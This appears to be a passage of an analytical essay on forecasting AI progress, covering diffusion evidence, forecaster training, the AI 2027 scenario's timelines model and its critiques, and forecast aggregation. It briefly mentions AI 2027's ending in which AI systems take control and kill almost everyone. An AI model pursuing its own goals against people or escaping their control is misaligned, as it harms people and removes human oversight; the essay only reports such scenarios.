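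Recursive self-improvement, the process behind Good's intelligence explosion, would also weaken the comparison. Scott Alexander made this central to his reply to the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that better software would not remove external obstacles such as regulation and slow-moving organisations. They mention air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the drawbacks. But they acknowledged that self-improvement would make their whole thesis more likely to be wrong. Narayanan (2026) repeats the qualification in *What will be left for us to work on?*, saying that the framework holds unless something like self-improvement breaks the pattern.

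A second weakness is that some technologies can be dangerous as soon as one group has them, even if widespread adoption takes decades. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the United States used atomic bombs less than seven years later. Commercial nuclear power began in the 1950s and has never supplied as much as a fifth of the world's electricity. A single determined government could build the bomb, while power stations needed investors, regulatory approval and acceptance from people living nearby. If the worst risks from AI resemble the bomb, slow diffusion through the economy offers little protection from them.

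Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this separation. They say that their economic and safety arguments hardly overlap, and that a reader can accept one without the other. The history of factories supports only the economic argument. Their safety argument depends on whether people can control AI systems by limiting and monitoring them, which is an engineering question.

*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 forum post, suggests that the essay remains popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be right, but it is no better an argument than saying that people believe in the singularity because they enjoyed science fiction.

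### What have use, revenue and jobs shown?

AI has spread widely and quickly, but most people used it lightly at first. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, although it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. They distinguish deployment, which gives people access, from diffusion, which changes how they work. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users were using them on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 to 12 per cent between 2023 and 2024.

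One of their figures is misleading. They point out that ChatGPT took about two months to reach 100 million users but had only 200 million a year or so later, which suggests that growth slowed once curious people had tried it. But by October 2025, OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users.

The combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew almost fivefold in 2025 but was still only about a thousandth of the size of the American economy. People can therefore see AI as extraordinary or as having barely begun to matter, depending on whether they look at the growth rate or the total. Anthropic's trillion-dollar valuation suggests that investors expect the growth to continue for some time.

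AI's early effects on jobs were small and uneven. In 2025, Stanford economists found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to other occupations since late 2022. That autumn, Yale's Budget Lab found no clear disruption in the labour market as a whole. Electricity's effects were also uneven. In the 1920s, it transformed manufacturing well before it transformed farming.

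The 2026 evidence fits the essay less well inside the AI industry, where the people who invent the technology are also the first to use it. At Anthropic, AI agents already work many more hours than employees do. Narayanan told a machine-learning conference that July that AI researchers and software engineers had faced the question of how to adapt before lawyers or journalists did. An AI company can use a new model without waiting for a regulator or a cautious client, so lessons from factories may not apply to the industry where self-improvement would start.

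Even there, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between tasks with answers that are easy to check, on which AI has improved rapidly, and open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers AI agents had produced.

So far, AI's abilities and its makers' revenue have grown much faster than its measured effect on most jobs. The essay predicts this, but people who expect AI to replace most workers in the 2030s would predict much the same for 2026. The essay also makes a bolder prediction, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. AI appeared to match superforecasters by July 2026, which doesn't refute that prediction, but a little more improvement could.

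The two camps also disagree less about the size of the change than their argument suggests. In spring 2026, the average AI expert on the LEAP panel expected AI's impact by 2040 to be about as large as electricity's, which is also the comparison Narayanan and Kapoor make. But 2040 is about 17 years after ChatGPT's release, while electricity took roughly 40 years to transform factories.

### An hour of training

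No experiment has randomly assigned forecasters to take a history degree, but one large experiment tested a small part of what history might teach, the use of reference classes. A reference class is a set of past cases used to estimate how likely a new one is. To estimate whether a government will fall this year, a forecaster can start with how often similar governments have fallen, then adjust for what is unusual about this one.

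Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, taught this habit to some volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a team in a forecasting competition that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Volunteers answered some of the 100 to 150 questions asked each year, such as whether Russia would test a long-range missile by a certain date. The researchers randomly chose which volunteers to train. The training took no more than an hour and also covered averaging independent opinions, using statistical models, updating on new evidence and avoiding common errors.

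| Year | Improvement in Brier score over untrained forecasters |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 12% |
| 3 | 6% |
| 4 | 7% |

The published statistics imply that the trained group outperformed the untrained group by about 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations. That would move an average forecaster to between the 62nd and 73rd percentile of the untrained group, which is an impressive gain from an hour of training.

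In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which of ten principles they had used. Explanations that relied on comparison classes were associated with more accurate forecasts, but those that relied on the political part of the training, such as identifying the key players and considering the influence of international institutions, were not. If forecasters mainly lacked knowledge of how politics works, we would expect the opposite.

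But the forecasters chose which boxes to tick, so this comparison is weaker than the experiment. In the first year, another group learned to question assumptions and imagine best and worst cases, and improved by 11 per cent, so reference classes can't be the only useful lesson. Chang and colleagues also didn't compare historians with other people. Their study shows that people benefit from a brief course in careful estimation, which a physicist can take as easily as a historian. The questions were settled within months, so it's uncertain how much the training would help with forecasts about AI in 2040.

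### When the past is too slow

Forecasting from past rates can mislead people when a trend speeds up. In 2021 the best AI score on MATH, the set of competition problems, was 6.9 per cent. The median forecast in Steinhardt's contest for June 2022 was 12.7 per cent, but the actual score was 50.3 per cent.

This may help explain why superforecasters underestimated AI in the 2022 tournament. McCluskey found that many of them dismissed recent progress as hype. They were using history, since AI's two earlier booms had ended in disappointment. The cases they chose made a third disappointment look likely, whereas someone who studied the steady growth in computing power would have expected more progress.

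Forecasts that extended past trends still did well in the tournament as a whole. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that simple rules performed well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen. Even the participants' combined forecasts, which were much more accurate than those of typical individuals, didn't clearly beat a rule that extended the trend.

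A forecaster also has to choose which historical precedent to use. Suppose someone wants to predict when AI will produce a surge in productivity, and assumes the delay will match that of an earlier technology. They could count the delay from ChatGPT's release in 2022.

| Technology | Start | Gains become clear | Delay | Implied date for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | 1769, Watt's patent | About 1830 | 61 years | 2083 |
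| Electricity | 1881, generating stations | 1919 | 38 years | 2060 |
| Computers | 1971, first microprocessor | About 1995 | 24 years | 2046 |

Each row is a sensible use of history, but the dates are up to 37 years apart. Three cases are far too few to establish a pattern, but a more optimistic forecaster might notice that each delay is a little over three-fifths of the one before, expect the next to last about 15 years, and predict 2037. Forecasters can choose the starting point just as freely. Starting in 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, makes the dates in every row ten years earlier.

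Knowing why the earlier delays happened is more useful than knowing how long they lasted. A mill owner in 1900 had to rebuild the mill to get the full benefit of electric motors. A hospital can use AI to transcribe its doctors' notes without rebuilding anything, but it has to wait for clinical trials before giving patients a drug designed by AI.

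## How do authors' assumptions enter a scenario, and what counteracts them?

A scenario's authors have to decide hundreds of things that no data can settle, such as how quickly a government will react or which company will lead. This gives their assumptions more chances to shape the result than a single forecast would. AI 2027, published in April 2025, is a good case study because its authors released the model behind their dates, paid people to find mistakes in it and later graded their own predictions.

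The scenario describes, month by month, how AI takes over AI research and surpasses people at every task by the end of 2027. It has two endings. In one, the United States races against China, and AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, the leading company slows down and people keep control.

### The authors and their method

Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the project, had worked on OpenAI's governance team. According to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), he wrote detailed internal reports there about how a race to AGI might unfold, and left because he thought the company was acting recklessly. Eli Lifland had studied how to make AI systems robust and ranked first on a RAND forecasting leaderboard. Thomas Larsen had done safety research at MIRI and founded the Center for AI Policy. Romeo Dean was a computer science student at Harvard, where, according to Astral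 Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he helped lead the AI safety student group. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

These five men knew a lot about AI companies, safety research and forecasting, but none was a historian or an economist. Kokotajlo had been thinking about a race between AI companies for years.

AI 2027's authors wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw it away and started again. By their own account, they weren't aiming for any particular ending. They wrote the disastrous ending first, then added a second because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of governments and companies, and got comments from more than 100 people. This brought in outside opinions, though the authors still decided how to use them.

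The evidence becomes weaker as the story goes on.

| Part of the scenario | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores to the end of 2026 | Mostly past trends, extended in a straight line |
| When AI can do all of a leading company's coding | METR's measurements, plus judgements about the shape of the trend and the level needed |
| How much AI then speeds up research | Mostly the authors' estimates |
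| What goals the AI systems develop | Theory and judgement |
| How the United States and China respond | Tabletop exercises and judgement |

AI 2027 warns that its forecasts become much less certain after 2026. It says the progression from AI that does most of a research engineer's job to AI that surpasses everyone could be up to five times faster or slower than described.

### From a 10 per cent guess to a date

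The second row of the table is the easiest to check, because the authors published their calculations. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimated when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. One of their two methods extends the trend in METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete.

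In early 2025 the time horizon at 80 per cent success was 15 minutes. METR had found that horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but every three and a half months from 2024. Lifland and Jurkovic chose 4.5 months as their central estimate of the doubling time. For the horizon a superhuman coder needs, Lifland estimated ten working years, with an 80 per cent range from one month to 1,200 years, while Jurkovic estimated six weeks.

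Lifland's ten years is 20,000 working hours, or 80,000 times the starting horizon, so AI needs about 16.3 doublings to reach it. At 4.5 months each, they would take about 73 months. But Lifland and Jurkovic thought the doublings might get faster even without AI helping with research. Lifland gave a 45 per cent weight to faster doublings, 45 per cent to steady ones and 10 per cent to slower ones. In the faster case, each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before.

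That 10 per cent is a guess, not a measurement. We can see how much it matters by calculating how long a series of doublings takes. If the first doubling takes time T and each later one is shorter than the one before by a fraction s, then n doublings take T × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ) / s.

| Each doubling is shorter by | Time for 16.3 doublings | Date, counting from March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73 months | April 2031 |
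| 5% | 51 months | June 2029 |
| 10% | 37 months | April 2028 |
| 15% | 28 months | July 2027 |

Choosing 10 per cent instead of zero therefore brings the date forward by three years. With Jurkovic's lower threshold, the same choice brings it forward by only 16 months, because AI needs fewer doublings to reach that threshold.

The full model draws most of its inputs at random from a range, repeats the calculation thousands of times, adds some months for making the AI cheap and fast enough, and shortens the wait to account for AI speeding up research along the way. With Lifland's inputs, this method gave a median date of August 2027.

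### What the critic changed

In June 2025 titotal, a blogger and computational physicist, published a long critique of the model. One objection was that if each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the last, an endless series of doublings takes only 45 months (4.5 / 0.1), so the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028 regardless of where it starts. An AI that could manage only 15-nanosecond tasks would reach that point on the same day as one that could manage 15-minute tasks.

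*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* answers that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, since a weaker AI would be at an earlier, slower part of the curve. This reply is reasonable and removes the absurd result. But anyone who adopts this curve with these numbers still assumes that AI will be able to do tasks of unlimited length before 2029.

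The authors give two reasons for expecting doublings to speed up. First, an AI that is better than people at everything could complete any task a person can, however long, so its horizon would be infinite. Doubling at a steady rate would never reach that point. Second, long tasks depend heavily on general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that can manage a one-year project may need to learn little more to manage a two-year one.

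Both arguments make some speedup plausible, but neither establishes when it starts or how strong it is. Lifland later tried to estimate the difficulty of successive doublings without looking at the implications for the model. His estimates suggested that the curve was too aggressive for short tasks. He found no better curve that was equally simple, so he kept this one and changed the central estimate from 10 to 8 per cent.

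titotal also pointed out that very different curves fit the past data about equally well, and the authors agree. Their defence is that people have to make plans that depend on AI timelines anyway, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. This is a good reason to build a model, but it doesn't tell readers how far to trust the date.

The critique also led the authors to find a bug. They had meant AI's speedup of research to rise slowly at first, from 1.1 times the normal rate to 8.5 times when the superhuman coder arrives. Halfway there, the speedup should have been 1.87, but the code made it 3.06. Fixing this made the median arrival date nine months later. All the corrections together, including some suggested by another critic, Peter Johnson, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027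 fell from about 55 to about 30 per cent.

The authors paid two critics $500 each and learned from them that their median was 27 months too early by their own standards. Criticism had less effect on their judgement about the curve. They admit that their thinking on it was underdeveloped when they published, but they say in their response that they should have given faster doublings more than a 45 per cent weight.

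### Why 2027?

Even before the corrections, 2027 was the authors' single most likely year, not their median, which was later because their forecasts had a long tail of later dates. Once Lifland had considered both methods and everything they left out, his median for a superhuman coder was 2030, and Jurkovic's was 2028. A scenario needs a date, and the most likely year is a sensible choice, but many readers took the title as a prediction. The authors added a note to the website in November 2025 to correct this.

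Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch also answered the question, and their combined median was 2033. Their answers help show how much the result depends on who chooses the model's inputs. The second method starts with the date when AI masters a benchmark of research tasks, then adds time for each remaining gap between the benchmark and real work. The first gap is task length, and there are six others.

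| Gap | Jurkovic | Lifland | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling large, complex programs | 3 months | 3 months | 11 months |
| Working without outside feedback | 3 months | 6 months | 18.3 months |
| Managing several linked projects | 1.2 months | 1.4 months | 2 months |
| Specialising in a company's own work | 0.4 months | 1.7 months | 2.4 months |
| Becoming cheap and fast | 6 months | 6.9 months | 13.5 months |
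| Anything else | 3 months | 5.5 months | 14.7 months |
| Sum of the central estimates | 17 months | 25 months | 62 months |

FutureSearch's estimate is the longest in every row. Its forecasters explained, for example, that an AI working without feedback would have to understand what dozens of colleagues want and how that changes. Lifland thought vaguer projects wouldn't be much harder for an AI that could already handle long ones, though he noted that progress on easily checked tasks had repeatedly outpaced its effect on real work. Everyone was answering the same question, so the difference lies in their assumptions, but we can't tell from three sets of answers whether temperament, training or something else explains it.

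### How the predictions have fared

In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65 per cent as fast as the scenario predicted. In July 2026 they added that newer data suggested about 75 per cent. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule, including the prediction that AI agents would be impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice.

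The scenario predicted a score of 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but the company took about four months longer than predicted to reach a valuation of $500 billion. The authors also imagined a leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals. By early 2026 they thought the real lead was two months at most.

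Some of these grades depend on choices made after the fact. METR's time horizon grew at 1.04 times the predicted pace when compared with a typical run of the April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times when compared with the graph originally published, which contained an error. The AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the scenario, got its 65 per cent by averaging over categories. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75 per cent, but nearly half of those were about computing power. The authors chose the method that gave the lower score, which counts in their favour, but it would still be better if someone else had done the grading.

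Members of the project also did well in the AI Digest survey for 2025. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Jonas Vollmer, a venture investor on the team, came 10th out of 413, Larsen 16th and Kokotajlo 41st. All three had expected too much progress on the questions where they did worst relative to other respondents. They did particularly well on public concern about AI, which most respondents overestimated.

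The authors' dates have moved in both directions since publication. In December, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) introduced a model that put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one did, largely because it predicted less help from AI before that point. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought the dates forward, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved them slightly earlier again. The largest change came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) returned the forecast to 2027.

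| Forecast made | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Lifland's median: 2030 |
| Around the end of 2025 | Full automation of coding | Kokotajlo's median: late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Full automation of coding | Kokotajlo's median: mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | AI better than the best human AI researchers | Kokotajlo: 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | AI better than the best human AI researchers | All the update's authors: likely in 2027 |

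Kokotajlo's temperament presumably didn't change between December 2025 and November 2026, so it can't explain these swings. It could still affect where his forecasts are centred, or how strongly he reacts to news.

The November revision rests mainly on METR's investigation of Anthropic. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) that METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. METR estimated that scores on an internal index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on assumptions about how hard the tests were. METR also concluded that faster growth in computing power couldn't explain the change, but the public version of its report leaves out the evidence for this.

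METR then guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI alone would make it about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), which Lifland and colleagues calculate is five months ahead of the original scenario. If AI's share were 40 per cent, AI alone would make progress only about 1.4 times as fast. METR has much better data than the authors had in April 2025, but an important step towards the new date again depends on somebody's judgement.

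The corrected model may therefore prove less accurate about the date than the one with the bug. That wouldn't justify the bug, because a model can reach roughly the right year through errors that happen to cancel out, and its authors would have no reason to expect that to happen again. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues themselves listed the disagreement over faster doublings among the "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from time horizons, and said they now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

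### A view from the civil service

In October 2023 the British Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, published *Future Risks of Frontier AI*. It contains five scenarios for 2030. In one, AI disappoints investors and many businesses struggle to use it. In another, companies automate a lot of work and the public turns against them. A third is a "Wild West" of moderately capable tools, many of them used by criminals and authoritarian states. The fourth features powerful but unpredictable open-source models. In the last, a company launches a service that it calls AGI, and the evidence seems to support the claim.

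| | AI 2027 | Government Office for Science |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | Superintelligence by the end of 2027 | From modest progress to a plausible AGI by 2030 |
| Adoption | Fastest inside the leading AI company | Uneven, with costs, failures and public resistance |
| Politics | A race between the United States and China | Jobs, crime, regulation and relations between states |
| Who acts | Company leaders, presidents, spies and the AI systems | Companies, criminals, workers, the public and governments |
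| Who is mostly absent | Parliaments, courts, most countries and ordinary employers | An AI that takes over the world |

The authors' jobs probably explain some of these differences. A former OpenAI employee centred the story on an AI company, while civil servants focused on the problems that reach a government department. In AI 2027, the world's future depends on how a committee of ten officials and company leaders votes, and America's allies can only protest. Readers in most countries would find nobody in the story whose job is to represent them.

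But the two documents also have different purposes. The Government Office for Science wanted to help officials test their plans against several possible futures, and it didn't say how likely each was. A scenario with a 5 per cent chance of happening can still be useful to a planner. AI 2027's stated goal is predictive accuracy, so it will have been wrong if European governments turn out to play a decisive part. If AI takes over in 2029, the civil servants will have left out something important, but they won't have made a wrong forecast.

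The British scenarios are also 18 months older, and AI advanced a good deal in that time. To find out how much the two groups disagree, somebody would have to ask both on the same day for the probability of the same event, as Lifland and Jurkovic did with FutureSearch.

### Stories and predictions can narrow what people consider

Convincing details may also make a scenario seem more probable to its readers, even though each added detail makes it less probable. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of people at a forecasting conference to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group to estimate the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland that year and that American-Soviet relations would then be broken off. The second group's estimate was more than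 three times as high, although an invasion followed by a break in relations can't be more likely than a break in relations for any reason.

In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) tested how people choose when they think an AI has predicted their choice. They did not test whether people who believe in AI imagine fewer futures for it, though the title might suggest that.

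Their experiments used a version of Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory. Participants could take both boxes or only the second. The first always held $1. Participants were told that the second held $3 if an AI had predicted they would take only that box, and nothing if it had predicted they would take both, though no AI was actually making predictions. The contents were fixed before they chose, so taking both boxes always paid a dollar more.

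In the first study, 41 per cent of people gave up the certain dollar when they believed an AI had made a prediction, compared with 26 per cent when a random wheel had filled the box. In a larger second study, 42 to 45 per cent gave it up with the AI and 15 per cent with the wheel. The effect weakened but didn't disappear after five wrong predictions in a row. In hypothetical situations such as a job interview, a human expert's prediction had a somewhat stronger effect than an AI's.

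The four studies, with 1,305 participants in total, are good evidence that a prediction about a person can change what that person does. They don't show that AI researchers imagine too few futures, or that reading a scenario changes anyone's forecast. Participants who knew more about AI were more likely to take only one box, but they were choosing over a few dollars, so the result is weak evidence at best about experts' timelines.

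### What averaging can do

Criticism, adversarial collaboration and training in using reference classes are all meant to improve each person's forecast. Combining forecasts can reduce error even if nobody improves, because the squared error of a group's average forecast equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their forecasts. The social scientist Scott Page calls this the **diversity prediction theorem**.

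The proof takes only a few lines. Call the forecasts x₁ to xₙ, their average m and the true value t. Each person's error is the sum of two parts:

xᵢ − t = (xᵢ − m) + (m − t)

Squaring both sides gives:

(xᵢ − t)² = (xᵢ − m)² + 2(xᵢ − m)(m − t) + (m − t)²

Now average over everyone. The middle term disappears, because the differences between the forecasts and their own average add up to zero. What remains is:

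average of (xᵢ − t)² = average of (xᵢ − m)² + (m − t)²

The first term on the right is the variance. Moving it to the other side gives the theorem.

Suppose that AI will reach some milestone in 12 years, and compare three panels.

| Forecasts (years) | Average forecast | Members' average squared error | Variance | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 10, 30 | 15 | 125.7 | 116.7 | 9 |
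| 5, 6, 7 | 6 | 36.7 | 0.7 | 36 |
| 5, 6, 7, 66 | 21 | 756.5 | 675.5 | 81 |

The second panel's members are better forecasters than the first's, with less than a third of the average squared error. Yet the first panel's average is closer to the truth, because its members' errors are in different directions and largely cancel. If an AI company's staff are like the second panel, they could each be fairly accurate and still do worse together than a more mixed group.

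The third panel shows why diversity isn't enough. Adding someone who says 66 years greatly increases the variance, but it increases the members' average error even more, so the group's estimate gets worse. The theorem holds for any set of numbers, but it doesn't guarantee that a new member will help.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 gives an idea of the gain in practice. The Forecasting Research Institute found that taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation. That is like moving from the middle of the group to about the 84th percentile. By contrast, the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be chance. For the short-range questions that have come due, combining people's forecasts mattered far more than which kind of forecaster they came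 from. (The theorem itself applies to averages and squared errors, so it describes medians only roughly.)

### When mixed panels fail

**Shared errors.** Averaging removes only the errors that differ between people. If everyone in the first panel above had added ten years to their answer, the variance would be the same, but the squared error of the average would rise from 9 to 169. In the 2022 tournament, both experts and superforecasters expected too little progress in AI, so no average of the two groups' typical forecasts would have corrected the underestimate. Hundreds of people answered the AI Digest survey, but their median forecast still overestimated public concern about AI more than threefold.

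Two groups can also disagree so strongly that their average forecast describes a future neither group expects. In a small pilot study, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight people with experience of AI research or AI forecasting, and ten superforecasters, how likely AI progress was to become three times faster before 2029. The median was 20 per cent in the first group and 8 per cent among the superforecasters. When asked to assume that AI could outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the groups nearly agreed, with medians of 20.5 and 18 per cent.

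The most useful finding is that the experts and superforecasters disagreed much more about how AI would affect society than about whether AI progress would speed up. The study asked about four extreme events, such as a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 or world energy use doubling in a year. The experts' median estimate was above 18 per cent for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 per cent. The gap remained even under the assumption of faster progress. An average of about 9 per cent might be a reasonable hedge for someone who can't tell which group is right, but it hides this disagreement. With so few participants, the exact figures don't mean much.

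**Token variety.** Suppose nine people forecast six years and one outsider forecasts 30, and the truth is again 12. The average is 8.4 years, so the outsider helps a little. The median is six, the same as it would be without the outsider. Using the median keeps cranks from skewing a panel's forecast, but it also removes the influence of a lone dissenter who knows something.

An outsider may also give in to the majority or to a famous colleague. Saeri and colleagues used anonymous rounds partly to reduce this pressure. But anonymity can't bring out different assumptions if the organisers invite people who differ in age, sex and nationality but learned about AI from the same few books. A panel's influence also depends on what it may change. FutureSearch's forecasters could put their own numbers into Lifland and Jurkovic's model, but the list of gaps was already set.

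Replacing specialists with people who know less can make forecasts worse, despite the added variety. In the tournament, the educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. The experts also underestimated AI progress less than the superforecasters did, so a panel without them would have been even more surprised.

Scenario writers can avoid some of this loss by giving outsiders the parts they know best. An economist or a hospital manager may know little about training AI models but know a good deal about how long employers take to reorganise, and a diplomat may see at once that a scenario leaves out most of the world's governments.
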